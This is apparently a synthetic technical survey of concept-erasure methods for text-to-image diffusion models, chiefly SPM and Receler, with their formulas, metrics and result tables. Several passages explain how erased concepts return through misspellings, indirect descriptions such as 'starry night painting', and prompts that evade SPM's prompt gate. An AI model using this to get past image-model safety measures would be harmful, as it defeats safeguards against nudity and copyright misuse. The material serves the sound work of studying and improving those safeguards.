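# Add-on modules and harmful-prompt detectors for erasing concepts from text-to-image diffusion models

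## How text-to-image diffusion works and what erasing a concept means

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by removing noise from a random starting image in many small steps. Most of the work described here uses Stable Diffusion, an open model from 2022. Its developers trained it on captioned images from the web. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) puts the main English training set at more than 2.3 billion image-caption pairs, and the set included unsafe images. The model can therefore produce nudity, violence, copyrighted cartoon characters and passable imitations of living painters' work.

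Concept erasure aims to stop a trained model from generating one chosen thing, the target concept, while leaving the rest of its output unchanged. Early methods mostly changed the model's weights. From late 2023, several groups instead left the pre-trained network (the base model) unchanged and added components to it. SPM and Receler insert small trained modules, called adapters, into its layers. SafeCFG applies a detector to the encoded prompt and redirects generation when the prompt is harmful.

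### From prompt to picture

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) divides Stable Diffusion into three networks. The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, called the text embedding. In version 1.4, each vector has 768 numbers. The U-Net, named after its U-shaped design, which shrinks an array and then enlarges it again, makes the image in compressed form. This takes far less computation than working on full-size pixels. A decoder then converts the result into pixels.

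Generation begins with an array of random noise. At each step, the U-Net receives the partly denoised image, the step number and the text embedding, and returns a noise prediction, which is an estimate of the noise left in each entry of the array. The sampling program subtracts a small part of that estimate and feeds the result back into the U-Net, typically about 50 times. The process takes many steps because predicting all the noise at once would be extremely hard, as Schramowski and colleagues point out. To train the network, developers add a known amount of noise to a real image and adjust the network until its prediction comes close to the noise they added.

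The prompt enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. These layers compute a query for each region of the partly generated image, and a key and a value for each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt. The better a region's query matches a token's key, the more that token's value contributes to the region. Self-attention layers pass information between regions and do not read the text. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar images of cars, only one of which was generated from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention contributed car features only when the word was present, while self-attention contributed them in both cases. A concept is therefore represented partly in cross-attention and partly in layers that do not read the text, so the effect of editing cross-attention alone depends on the prompt's wording.

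### Guidance, forwards and backwards

Left to itself, the U-Net follows a prompt rather loosely. The standard remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replaced the condition with an empty one at random, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without a prompt. During generation the program runs the network both ways and exaggerates the difference:

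guided prediction = ε(c) + s(ε(c) − ε(empty))

Here ε(c) is the noise prediction for the prompt c, ε(empty) is the prediction for an empty prompt, and s is the guidance scale. At s = 0, the result is just ε(c). Larger values of s produce images that match the prompt better but vary less.

Many software packages write the same rule as ε(empty) + (1 + s)(ε(c) − ε(empty)) and call 1 + s the scale. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) defines the scale this way, with 1 as the lowest value. In these packages, the common setting of 7.5 corresponds to s = 6.5.

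If the network predicts 0.2 for one entry of the array with the empty prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "a cat", the prompt raises the prediction by 0.3. With s = 2, the guided value is 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1. In a package that defines the scale as 1 + s, the same result requires a scale of 3, since 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1.

Now suppose the picture must not show a cat. Negative guidance reverses the sign, so a scale of 2 gives 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.1, which is below the empty-prompt value of 0.2. A scale of 0.5 gives 0.35, which is still on the cat side of 0.2, and a scale of 1 gives exactly 0.2. The scale must exceed 1 to move the image away from cats rather than only reduce or cancel the prompt's effect.

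Guidance amplifies unwanted content along with everything else in the prompt. *SafeCFG* (Pan, Zha and colleagues, 2024) tested Stable Diffusion on prompts for sexual content and found detectable nudity in 11 per cent of the images without guidance and in 61 per cent at a guidance scale of 7.5. The paper argues that plain negative guidance also degrades harmless images, because it is applied at the same strength for every prompt. Some newer models have no separate guidance step to reverse. According to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), SD3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell, which produce an image in a few steps, are trained to reproduce the guided result in a single pass, so their ε(c) already includes the effect of guidance.

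### What counts as success

An erasure has to pass three tests, the first of which is that the target must disappear. Something else must then appear in its place. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023) have the user name a replacement, such as an ordinary cat for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat. The replacement is generally called the surrogate concept, and it is often the empty prompt.

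Erasure must also leave other concepts unchanged, a requirement called preservation, or locality in *Receler*. The concepts most at risk are usually those that look like the target or are merely spelled like it. *ACE* (2025) gives the example of a model that has had cats erased but should still draw a caterpillar or a person named Cat.

Finally, rewording a prompt must not bring the erased concept back. Kumari and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style and found that the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his picture. When they changed only the text embedding, the misspelling "Van Gough" recovered the style, but changing the cross-attention layers prevented this. Robustness here means resisting misspellings, indirect descriptions and prompts that an attacker has optimised to recover the concept.

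The first two tests conflict, since erasing more of a concept also does more damage to other images. Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity at three settings of their erasing strength η, which sets how far training pushes the model from the target. At η = 1 they removed 83 per cent of the nudity cases, and a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects fell by 7 per cent. At η = 3 the figures were 88 and 14 per cent, and at η = 10 they were 92 and 34 per cent. Raising η from 1 to 10 therefore removed only another 9 per cent of the nudity cases, while the drop in accuracy grew almost fivefold.

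### The measures and their blind spots

Nearly every paper in this field relies on the same few prompt sets and automatic scores.

I2P is a set of 4,703 real user prompts that Schramowski and colleagues chose because they tend to produce inappropriate images, often without naming anything inappropriate. It is a fair test of accidental harm but a weak test of robustness, since the users were not trying to defeat an erasure. Many of the prompts are also unrelated to nudity. Gandikota and colleagues found exposed body parts in only 796 of the images that the unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4 generated from them, about one for every six prompts.

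NudeNet, an image classifier, detects exposed body parts in such pictures. Gandikota and colleagues found that it gave false positives for male genitalia, and they had to check by hand. Its counts also vary with the version and the counting method. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained on filtered data, and Gandikota and colleagues found 417 images with exposed parts among its outputs, 48 per cent fewer than from v1.4. *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced SPM, used NudeNet v3 and put the reduction at less than 30 per cent.

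Q16 is a classifier for other inappropriate content, such as violence and illegal acts. It classifies each picture as a whole, so it does not identify which harmful content remains. Neither detector can replace the other. When Pan and colleagues tested a model with nudity erased, the NudeNet rate fell from 0.61 to 0.16, but Q16 still flagged 37 per cent of the pictures generated from violent prompts, down from 46 per cent. Both detectors would also pass a picture of meaningless texture, so a collapsed model would be rated safe.

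Preservation is usually tested on COCO-30k, a set of about 30,000 captions of everyday photographs, and scored with FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. When generated images are compared with real photographs, FID measures general picture quality. It can miss severe damage to particular concepts, such as cartoon characters, which the captions seldom mention. When Lyu and colleagues erased Snoopy with the method of Gandikota and colleagues, the COCO-30k FID rose only from 13.24 to 13.68. They then compared pictures of Mickey Mouse from before and after the erasure and got an FID of 129. This score is not directly comparable with the COCO-30k scores, but it would have been close to zero if the erasure had left Mickey intact.

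FID can improve after an erasure. Gandikota and colleagues measured 14.50 for the base model and 13.68 for their version with nudity erased, and suggested that this was because COCO contains no nudity. FID scores are also hard to compare across papers. The same group could not reproduce the published score for the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, obtaining 25.29 instead of 18.76.

The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text, but it is a very insensitive measure of preservation. Across the methods that Pan and colleagues compared on Stable Diffusion v1.4, it stayed between 0.38 and 0.40, while FID ranged from 14 to 28. In tests by Gandikota and colleagues, real photographs scored slightly lower against their own captions (0.1561) than generated images did (0.1592), so a high score doesn't prove that an image is good. The score is more useful for checking the target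 concept, where a large drop suggests that the concept has been erased.

### Four earlier methods

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) steers the model during generation, without training. At each step it runs the U-Net three times, with the empty prompt, the user's prompt, and a text that lists unwanted content, from "hate" and "nudity" to "theft". It compares the last two predictions entry by entry and subtracts a push towards the unwanted content only where a threshold marks the user's prompt as leading there. SLD subtracts nothing during a warm-up period, which helps keep the picture's composition. Pan and colleagues found that going from the weakest to the strongest setting cut the nudity rate from 0.23 to 0.06 but worsened FID on clean pictures from 15.89 to 21.03. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, 2026) continues this line of work, also without fine-tuning.

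Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, builds negative guidance into the weights. It keeps a frozen copy of the model and trains a second copy for 1,000 steps, so that the prediction for the target concept c matches

ε(empty) − η(ε(c) − ε(empty))

with both terms computed by the frozen copy. With the cat's numbers and η = 1 the training target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, the value that a reversed guidance scale of 2 gave above. (η counts from the empty-prompt prediction and s from the prompted one, hence the difference of one.) ESD needs no images, only the name of the concept. One variant, ESD-x, changes the cross-attention layers and suits artists' names. The other, ESD-u, changes the remaining layers and suits nudity, which often appears without any word for it in the prompt. On I2P, ESD-u cut the 796 images with exposed body parts to 134. With whole classes of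 objects it did less well. On average over ten classes, a classifier's accuracy on the erased class fell from 78 to 13 per cent, and on the nine others from 78 to 63. Churches lost their crosses and remained churches.

Concept Ablation, by Kumari and colleagues, trains the model towards a named substitute concept instead of away from the target. To erase "Grumpy Cat", they generated 1,000 pictures of cats from 200 prompts, replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts, and trained the model until its prediction for each changed prompt matched its prediction for the original. This takes about five minutes per concept.

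Unified Concept Editing (UCE) erases concepts without training steps. It replaces the cross-attention matrices, which convert the text embedding into keys and values. According to *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024), the new matrix W minimises the sum of two squared errors. The first is between W's output for each target concept and the old matrix's output for its replacement. The second is between W's output and the old matrix's output for every concept on a list to be preserved. A formula gives W directly. Someone has to write the list, and *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) reports that ChatGPT was used to write UCE's.

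These methods are old for this field but still in use. *Haste Makes Waste?* describes ESD's loss as the main erasing term in many later fine-tuning methods.

### The case for leaving the weights alone

The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that removes Snoopy also affects how it processes everything else. ESD does nothing to limit this side effect because its training target covers only the erased concept. *CRCE* (2025) objects that this ignores both related and unrelated concepts. Concept Ablation adds a term that protects the surrogate, and UCE protects the concepts on its list, but people may ask for many more things than either method protects.

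Lyu and colleagues measured how much erasing one concept affects pictures of others. After ESD erased Snoopy, the FID between old and new pictures was 114 for SpongeBob, 72 for Pikachu and 55 for "legislator", a general concept they had picked at random. For Concept Ablation, the figures were 79, 71 and 56. The harm grew as they erased more concepts. With ESD, the FID for Pikachu rose to 114 after they also erased Mickey, and to 137 after they added SpongeBob. Lyu and colleagues had developed a competing method, but Gandikota and colleagues had reported the same kind of interference in their own object tests, and Kumari and colleagues found that removing Van Gogh's style degraded Monet's.

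The other complaint was that the work had to be repeated for each model. Hobbyists and companies have fine-tuned many versions of Stable Diffusion, and an edit computed for one version's weights is not made for another's. Lyu and colleagues put ESD at 0.7 GPU-hours per concept and model. At that rate, erasing twenty concepts from five models takes 70 GPU-hours, and each new concept must then be erased from all five.

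An add-on module was meant to ease both problems. Developers could train it once, using a training target similar to ESD's, and reuse it across models. If the module stays inactive on a harmless prompt, the image for that prompt doesn't change. The base weights don't change either, so the model can draw the erased concept again if someone removes the module.

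## The inserted adapter and the target it is trained towards

SPM adds a pair of vectors to each of many layers in the U-Net, while Receler adds a small network after each cross-attention layer. Their training targets come from almost the same formula, which originated in ESD.

### SPM's two vectors

Most layers of the U-Net take a list of numbers x and multiply it by a weight matrix W to produce a new list, y = Wx. SPM, short for semi-permeable membrane, adds a second term:

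y = Wx + (v_reg · x) v_sig

Here v_reg and v_sig are two lists of trained numbers, the first as long as the layer's input and the second as long as its output. The dot product v_reg · x multiplies v_reg and x entry by entry and adds up the results, giving a single number that measures how much of a certain pattern the input contains. The module multiplies v_sig by this number and adds the result to the layer's output as a correction. Lyu and colleagues call v_reg the regulator and v_sig the erasing signal. They describe the adapter as one-dimensional because the input affects the correction only through that single number.

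For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might have v_reg = (1, −1) and v_sig = (−2, 0.5). For the input (3, 1), the dot product with v_reg is 3 − 1 = 2, so the module adds 2 × (−2, 0.5) = (−4, 1). For the input (2, 2), the dot product is zero, so the output is the same as the base model's. For the input (1, 3), the dot product is −2, so the module adds (4, −1), which is the first correction with its sign reversed. The module has no threshold, so it changes the output for every input whose dot product with v_reg is not exactly zero.

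One can also write the correction as a matrix. In the example its rows are (−2, 2) and (0.5, −0.5), both multiples of v_reg, so it has rank one. A developer could add this matrix to W once and discard the two vectors, leaving an ordinary edited model. The base model stays intact only because the developer stores the correction separately. SPM also has a gate that changes the adapter's strength from prompt to prompt, which a fixed matrix could not reproduce.

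The two vectors add few parameters. A layer with 1,280 inputs and 1,280 outputs has 1,638,400 weights, and its adapter has 2,560 parameters, or one for every 640 weights. Lyu and colleagues put the addition to the whole model at about 0.05 per cent.

Before training, v_sig starts at zero and v_reg starts at random values scaled to the size of the layer. The correction is then zero for every input, so training starts from exactly the base model. If both vectors started at zero, the adapter would never learn. Each training step changes v_sig in proportion to v_reg · x, and changes v_reg by an amount that depends on the current v_sig, so both would stay at zero. With a random v_reg, v_sig changes on the first step and v_reg can change on the next.

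### Where the modules sit

Lyu and colleagues insert SPM into the U-Net's linear layers and its convolution layers, which combine information from neighbouring positions in the image. The adapter therefore acts both inside and outside cross-attention, where the prompt enters the network. Acting outside cross-attention matters for erasing nudity, for which ESD also had to change layers there.

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) inserts a module called an eraser only directly after each cross-attention layer, where the content of the prompt has just entered the image features. The eraser computes a correction for each region of the image and adds it to the layer's output. It consists of two linear layers with a GELU activation function between them. The first linear layer compresses a region's vector to 128 numbers. GELU passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces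 large negative ones to nearly zero. The second linear layer expands the result to the original length.

GELU lets the eraser respond to a pattern without making the reverse correction when the opposite pattern appears, which SPM's pair of vectors cannot do. It also means that no fixed matrix can reproduce the eraser's effect, so a developer cannot merge the eraser into the base weights.

It is also larger than SPM's adapter. At a layer with 1,280 channels, its two matrices of width 128 hold 327,680 weights, 128 times as many as SPM uses for a layer of that size. The gap is much narrower over the whole network because SPM is inserted into far more layers. Huang and colleagues report that their erasers amount to 0.37 per cent of the U-Net's parameters.

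They chose this placement partly in response to methods such as UCE, which edit only the key and value matrices. In their view, such an edit cuts the link between particular words and the image, so a model with "car" erased will still draw a jeep. An eraser placed after the layer works on what the prompt has contributed to the picture, whichever words the user chose. This reasoning supports the placement but does not prove that it is enough, and they still found it necessary to train the eraser against reworded prompts.

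The strength of a separate module can also be adjusted after training. Huang and colleagues multiplied the eraser's output by different factors and generated the same scene each time. Larger factors tended to erase the target more thoroughly but also to change more of the rest of the image. At a factor of 2, a bird in the lower right corner disappeared, but some wood turned into a fence.

### The training target

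Both groups train their modules to change the noise prediction for the target concept. In SPM, the prediction with the adapter attached should match

ε(surrogate) − η(ε(target) − ε(surrogate))

where the base model, without the adapter, computes every term. The difference in brackets is the effect of asking for the target instead of the surrogate. The formula starts from the surrogate's prediction and moves η times that difference in the opposite direction. The erasing loss is the squared distance between the adapter's prediction and this value, averaged over images and denoising steps.

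Suppose that, for one entry of the array, the base model predicts 0.5 for "cat" and 0.4 for the surrogate "dog". With η = 1, the training target is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which is farther from the cat's value than the dog's value is. With η = 0, the target would be 0.4, and the adapter would learn to draw a dog when asked for a cat. Concept Ablation uses this second kind of target.

Huang and colleagues train Receler with ESD's formula, which is the same as SPM's when the surrogate is the empty prompt. Lyu and colleagues use the empty prompt as SPM's surrogate in all their main experiments, and both groups set η to 1, so the two modules have the same training target in these experiments, 2ε(empty) − ε(target). SPM and Receler differ in the shape and position of the module and in the measures each group adds to protect other content or resist rewording.

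With the empty prompt as the target, the developer doesn't have to choose a replacement, which can be difficult for something like an artist's style. SPM can also use a named surrogate as the target. Lyu and colleagues trained adapters that turned Luke Skywalker into Darth Vader, Wonder Woman into the actress Gal Gadot, and the Joker into either Heath Ledger or Batman.

The subtraction has a meaning in terms of probability. Apart from a negative factor that depends on the noise level, a noise prediction approximates the gradient of the logarithm of the noisy image's probability, which is the direction of change that makes the image more probable. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, and subtracting them divides. At each noise level, the training target therefore corresponds to a distribution proportional to

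p(image | surrogate) × [p(image | surrogate) / p(image | target)]^η

The first factor favours images that suit the surrogate. The second penalises images that are more probable under the target's name than under the surrogate's. When the surrogate is the empty prompt, Bayes' rule reduces the expression to p(image) / p(target | image)^η, up to a constant. An image becomes less probable as the target becomes more recognisable in it, and η sets how steep this penalty is.

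### Training without images

In each training step, the program starts generating an image from the target's name and stops partway. It runs this partial image through the base model twice, once with the target's name and once with the surrogate, and computes the training target from the two predictions. It then runs the same image through the model with the adapter attached, again with the target's name, and adjusts the adapter to bring this prediction closer to the training target. Lyu and colleagues repeat this 3,000 times for each concept. Unlike ESD, the program needs no second copy of the network, because switching the adapter off gives the base model's predictions.

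As with ESD, the developer has to supply only the name of the concept, because the base model computes the training targets and the generator itself produces the partly denoised images. This saves a lot of work. Lyu and colleagues report that Selective Amnesia, which retrains the model on generated pictures, needed more than 80 GPU-hours to generate them.

A concept's name is also a narrow description of what to erase, because the base model may connect the same content with other words. A training step that uses only "airplane" does not train the adapter on prompts that ask for a jet. Huang and colleagues therefore extend the target's text embedding with learned vectors that imitate rewordings, and apply the same erasing loss to the longer embedding.

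Some later work requires no training. Lee (2025), in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text to Image Diffusion Models*, uses a few generation steps to determine the low-rank matrices and simple gate that make up the module.

### Tests of adapter size and erasing strength

SPM passes everything through one number, so a wider adapter might erase better. Lyu and colleagues tested this on Mickey Mouse, using one, two, four and eight pairs of vectors per layer. For each concept, they wrote 80 prompts from fixed templates, such as "graffiti of the Mickey", and generated ten images from each prompt.

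The CLIP score for Mickey fell from 71.94 in the base model to 63.04 with one pair of vectors. It showed no trend as more pairs were added, at 61.96 with two, 62.70 with four and 62.01 with eight. Other concepts showed no trend either. The FID between old and new pictures of Snoopy stayed between 31.2 and 32.1 at all four sizes, and the COCO-30k FID stayed between 13.23 and 13.26. Lyu and colleagues concluded that one dimension is enough.

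This comparison used SPM with its two protective parts switched on, a training term that anchors other concepts and the prompt gate. Both parts limit how much the adapter erases, so they could have hidden an advantage of the wider versions. Another test makes this less likely. With both parts removed, the one-dimensional adapter brought Mickey's CLIP score down to 45.68, so it had the capacity to erase far more than it did in the size comparison. A test on one cartoon character cannot show whether one dimension is also enough for a concept as varied as nudity.

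The group also trained adapters to erase Snoopy at four values of η. The error rate in the table is the percentage of Snoopy images that CLIP classifies as the surrogate rather than as Snoopy. A higher rate means more thorough erasure. For the other characters and concepts, FID compares images generated before and after the erasure.

| η | CLIP score, Snoopy | Error rate, Snoopy (%) | FID, Mickey | FID, SpongeBob | FID, dog | FID, legislator | FID, COCO-30k |
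|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 74.43 | 0.62 | – | – | – | – | 13.24 |
| 0.5 | 57.49 | 18.13 | 27.06 | 30.44 | 9.76 | 6.50 | 13.24 |
| 1 | 55.48 | 20.12 | 28.39 | 30.75 | 10.11 | 7.40 | 13.24 |
| 3 | 52.86 | 31.75 | 28.90 | 32.41 | 11.65 | 8.66 | 13.24 |
| 10 | 50.59 | 41.38 | 29.80 | 33.75 | 12.57 | 10.08 | 13.26 |

Most of the fall in the CLIP score occurs at the lowest setting, η = 0.5. Raising η to 10 lowers the score by another seven points and slightly changes neighbouring concepts. The largest proportional change is for "legislator", the concept least related to Snoopy, whose FID rises by more than half from a low starting point. The COCO-30k score barely changes.

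Even at η = 10, CLIP assigned 59 per cent of the pictures to Snoopy. ESD did much better by this measure, with an error rate of 77.62 per cent. Lyu and colleagues consider SPM's erasure sufficient because their sample pictures no longer show the character. In the Mickey tests, they attribute the lower scores of more aggressive versions to changes elsewhere in the picture, such as the background. That is plausible, because CLIP compares each picture only with "Snoopy" and an empty text, and a picture of another cartoon dog may be closer to "Snoopy". The error rate therefore probably understates the erasure, though by how much is unclear.

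### Why the erasing loss damages other concepts

The small drift in the table is largely due to the anchoring term and the gate. When Lyu and colleagues erased Mickey with the erasing loss alone, the FID was 103.50 for Snoopy, 120.97 for SpongeBob and 60.61 for "legislator". With both protections, it was 31.28, 36.02 and 10.67. The unprotected results are close to those for ESD when it erased Snoopy. The comparison is rough because the erased characters differ, but without these protections, an adapter with about 0.05 per cent of the model's parameters did roughly as much damage as retraining the weights.

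Huang and colleagues compared retraining all of a model's weights with training only an add-on module, the eraser, using the same erasing loss. They erased one of ten everyday classes, such as airplanes or cats, and used an object detector to check whether the model could still draw the other nine. The detector found the requested object in 87.9 per cent of the base model's pictures, 75.2 per cent after full retraining, and 77.4 per cent after training only the eraser. Using the add-on module therefore recovered about 2 of the 13 percentage points lost to full retraining.

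As with ESD, this happens because the loss contains only the target concept. In the two-dimensional example, the input (3, 1) received the correction (−4, 1). The input (5, 3) has the same dot product with v_reg, so it receives the same correction, whatever concept it comes from. If (3, 1) came from a picture of Mickey and (5, 3) from a picture of SpongeBob, the module would alter both, and the loss would not measure the damage to SpongeBob because no training step includes him.

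The loss does not favour a v_reg that responds only to something peculiar to Mickey, though training could produce one. Every image in training is an attempt at Mickey, so a v_reg that responds to black outlines, or to a feature that almost all images share, can reduce the loss just as well. To confine the correction to the target, the developers have to bring in something besides the target. Lyu and colleagues use other points in the text embedding space, and Huang and colleagues use the regions of the picture that the target does not occupy.

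## SPM: protecting other concepts by their distance in text space

SPM protects other concepts in two ways, both of which depend on how close another text is to the target's name in the space of text embeddings. Latent anchoring acts during training, and the prompt gate, which Lyu and colleagues call facilitated transport, acts whenever someone generates a picture.

### Latent anchoring

At each training step, the program picks four other text embeddings to serve as anchors. It predicts the noise for each anchor with the adapter switched on and again with it switched off. The anchoring loss is the squared difference between the two predictions, so it is zero when the adapter leaves the anchors alone. The total loss is

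erasing loss + λ × anchoring loss

and Lyu and colleagues set λ to 1,000. Because both losses are squares, a departure of 0.01 per entry on the anchors costs as much as an error of about 0.32 on the target. The anchoring loss starts at zero and begins to matter once the adapter has learned a correction that spills over.

In the earlier example of a layer with two inputs, the module gave Mickey's pattern (3, 1) and SpongeBob's pattern (5, 3) the same correction. With SpongeBob as an anchor, training can turn v_reg towards (3, −5). The dot product of (3, −5) with Mickey's pattern is 9 − 5 = 4, and with SpongeBob's it is 15 − 15 = 0, so the module still changes Mickey but leaves SpongeBob unchanged. In a layer with two inputs, a single anchor fixes the direction of v_reg, apart from its sign. A layer with 1,280 inputs has room for far more anchors, though v_reg still cannot be at right angles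 to every pattern that people's prompts produce.

Some anchors come up more often than others. The probability of picking an embedding c is proportional to

(1 − |cos(c, target)|)^α

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. With α = 1, the value that Lyu and colleagues used, an embedding with similarity 0.9 to the target has a weight of 0.1, and one with similarity 0.2 has a weight of 0.8. The program therefore picks the second eight times as often. With α = 2 it would pick it 64 times as often.

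SPM protects near neighbours less because the nearest ones are often other names for the target. If "Mickey" served as an anchor while "Mickey Mouse" was being erased, one loss would restore the character that the other removed. Lyu and colleagues put the similarity of these two names at 0.98, which gives "Mickey" a weight of only 0.02. "Mouse" and "Mickey Mouse" have a similarity of 0.89, as do "Superman" and "Batman". In their sample pictures, the Mickey Mouse adapter also removed "Mickey" but left ordinary mice largely intact, and the Batman adapter left Superman largely intact.

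Text similarity does not distinguish a synonym of the erased concept from a different but related concept. An adapter that erases Batman should not affect Superman, but Superman's protection weight is 0.11, about a seventh of the weight given to a text with a similarity of 0.2.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, take nearly the opposite view of which concepts need protection. Their method edits the model's weights. It first computes the edit that would erase the target if nothing else mattered, and measures how far this edit shifts the output for each concept on a list. It then protects only the concepts that shift by more than the average. They argue that protecting the others brings little benefit and narrows the choice of edits. The narrower choice is mainly a problem for their own method, in which each protected concept rules out some directions of change. The small benefit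 is relevant to SPM too, since a training run of 3,000 steps uses only 12,000 anchors, and few of them are lookalikes. But distant concepts still need some protection, since the unprotected Mickey adapter badly damaged "legislator", a concept very remote from a cartoon mouse.

Li and colleagues also object to SPM's anchors. They describe them as embeddings with random noise added, and argue that the results often correspond to no coherent picture. If they are right, part of the training protects output that nobody would ask for. They instead add noise only in directions that the layer's weight matrix hardly amplifies, which keeps the altered embedding close in meaning to the original.

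Concept Ablation and Selective Amnesia retrain on generated pictures. Lyu and colleagues worked with embeddings instead because they considered a few thousand hand-made prompts too narrow a sample of what a model can draw. Their results are consistent with this. Erasing Snoopy raised the COCO-30k FID from 13.24 to 15.42 with Concept Ablation and to 16.84 with Selective Amnesia, but left it at 13.24 with SPM.

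### The prompt gate

Anchoring reduces the spill but does not eliminate it. The gate therefore multiplies the adapter's correction by a number γ, which depends on the prompt:

y = Wx + γ(v_reg · x) v_sig

γ = the larger of text similarity and token overlap

Text similarity is the cosine similarity between the whole prompt and the target's name, as encoded by CLIP, a model trained to match texts with images. Token overlap is the share of the name's tokens that also occur in the prompt. The same γ applies in every layer and at every denoising step because the formula does not use the image.

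Lyu and colleagues explain the second measure with the prompt "The swirling night sky above the village, in the style of Van Gogh". Its text similarity to "Van Gogh" is only 0.46, because its embedding also reflects the sky and the village. With text similarity alone, the adapter would run at less than half strength on a prompt that names the painter. But the prompt contains every token of the name, so the overlap is 1 and γ rises to 1.

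Token overlap doesn't measure meaning. In *ACE*'s example of a person named Cat, the prompt would have an overlap of 1 with the target "cat", so the adapter would run at full strength. "A cat in a garden" would score 0.5 against the target "Grumpy Cat", if each word is one token. In such cases the picture is protected only if the trained adapter responds weakly to it.

The formula also has no threshold below which the adapter switches off, so a γ of 0.2 still applies a fifth of the correction. Related names score much higher. If the gate measures similarity as the Batman comparison did, the Batman adapter runs at 0.89 of full strength for the prompt "Superman". Superman was still preserved in the sample pictures, which suggests that most of the protection for closely related concepts comes from what the adapter learned in training.

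The gate is code that reads the prompt and is separate from the two trained vectors. Software that loads the vectors as an ordinary low-rank adapter will omit the gate, so the adapter will act at the same strength on every prompt.

### Prompts that imply the concept without naming it

If a user shortens the Van Gogh prompt to "The swirling night sky above the village", the token overlap is zero, which leaves only text similarity. That similarity is unlikely to exceed the 0.46 measured with the painter's name included, so the adapter would run at half strength or less, even though the base model may well paint the scene in Van Gogh's style.

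Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, tried a prompt of this kind, "A painting of starry night," after using SPM to erase Van Gogh's style. The picture still had the style. They attribute this to the title and the style occurring together so often that the title alone evokes the style. They show one picture, which is enough to establish that the failure happens but not how often.

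The gate is probably only part of the cause, since Kumari and colleagues found that almost the same prompt bypassed Concept Ablation, which has no gate. In SPM, anchoring may add to the problem, because phrases some distance from the painter's name are likely anchors, and training on them teaches the adapter to leave such phrases alone. A misspelling such as "Van Gough" falls in between, with an overlap of about 0.5, because it shares one of the name's two words.

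Both protections treat a prompt's distance from the erased concept's name as a sign that the prompt is harmless. This is reasonable when a user wants a picture of a legislator, but it fails when someone wants the erased style and describes it without naming it.

### SPM and ESD on Snoopy

Lyu and colleagues erased Snoopy with SPM and three earlier methods, then generated 800 pictures of each test concept from the same 80 templates as before. The error rate should be high for Snoopy and low for Mickey, which they were not trying to erase.

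| Method | CLIP score, Snoopy | Error rate, Snoopy (%) | CLIP score, Mickey | Error rate, Mickey (%) | FID, dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 74.43 | 0.62 | 71.94 | 2.50 | – |
| ESD | 44.50 | 77.62 | 54.01 | 45.13 | 45.94 |
| Concept Ablation | 59.81 | 5.50 | 64.51 | 20.00 | 96.36 |
| Selective Amnesia | 64.59 | 0.25 | 72.54 | 2.88 | 75.72 |
| SPM | 55.48 | 20.12 | 71.52 | 2.88 | 10.11 |

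ESD removed far more of Snoopy than SPM did, by either measure, but it also removed much of Mickey. After ESD, CLIP no longer recognised Mickey in 45 per cent of the pictures meant to show him, while SPM left his scores almost unchanged. Concept Ablation's FID for dogs was high because Lyu and colleagues had chosen "dog" as its replacement for Snoopy and so trained it on dogs directly.

SPM removed more of Snoopy than Concept Ablation or Selective Amnesia and preserved Mickey at least as well as either, so it beat both in this test. ESD removed Snoopy more thoroughly than SPM but damaged other cartoons, so the choice between them depends on what the developer needs. A company facing a legal claim over one character might accept that damage, but a general image service probably would not.

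### What the two protections cost

To find out how much each protection contributes, Lyu and colleagues erased Mickey four times, with and without each part.

| Version | CLIP score, Mickey | Error rate, Mickey (%) | FID, Snoopy | FID, SpongeBob | FID, Pikachu | FID, dog | FID, legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.94 | 2.50 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Neither part | 45.68 | 78.88 | 103.50 | 120.97 | 98.70 | 37.80 | 60.61 |
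| Anchoring only | 53.67 | 35.12 | 50.33 | 57.35 | 42.69 | 16.52 | 27.29 |
| Gate only | 54.06 | 41.12 | 42.25 | 44.54 | 35.61 | 17.69 | 28.34 |
| Both | 63.04 | 13.50 | 31.28 | 36.02 | 25.62 | 7.40 | 10.67 |

The adapter lowered Mickey's CLIP score by 26 points without protection and by 9 with both parts of the protection. The protection reduced the damage to Snoopy by 70 per cent, but it also reduced the measured removal of Mickey by about two thirds.

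Either the gate or anchoring alone reduces removal by about 8 points and more than halves the FID of every other concept. Adding anchoring to the gate reduces removal by another 9 points. It also lowers the FIDs of the other cartoon characters by between 19 and 28 per cent, and those of "dog" and "legislator" by 58 and 62 per cent. The nearest neighbours therefore gain least from the addition, as one would expect from a rule that picks distant anchors more often.

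The gate weakened the erasure of Mickey, raising its CLIP score by more than 8 points, which is puzzling. Every test prompt for Mickey contains the word "Mickey", so the token overlap is 1 and γ should be 1 as well. The adapter should then act on these prompts exactly as it would without the gate. The software may apply γ differently from the published formula, for instance when it processes the negative prompt used in these tests. Lyu and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

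### Does the remaining score mean that Mickey is still there?

Lyu and colleagues deny that the higher score means Mickey is still present. The character is gone from all four versions of their sample pictures, so they attribute the differences in score to the background and see little use in lowering the score further.

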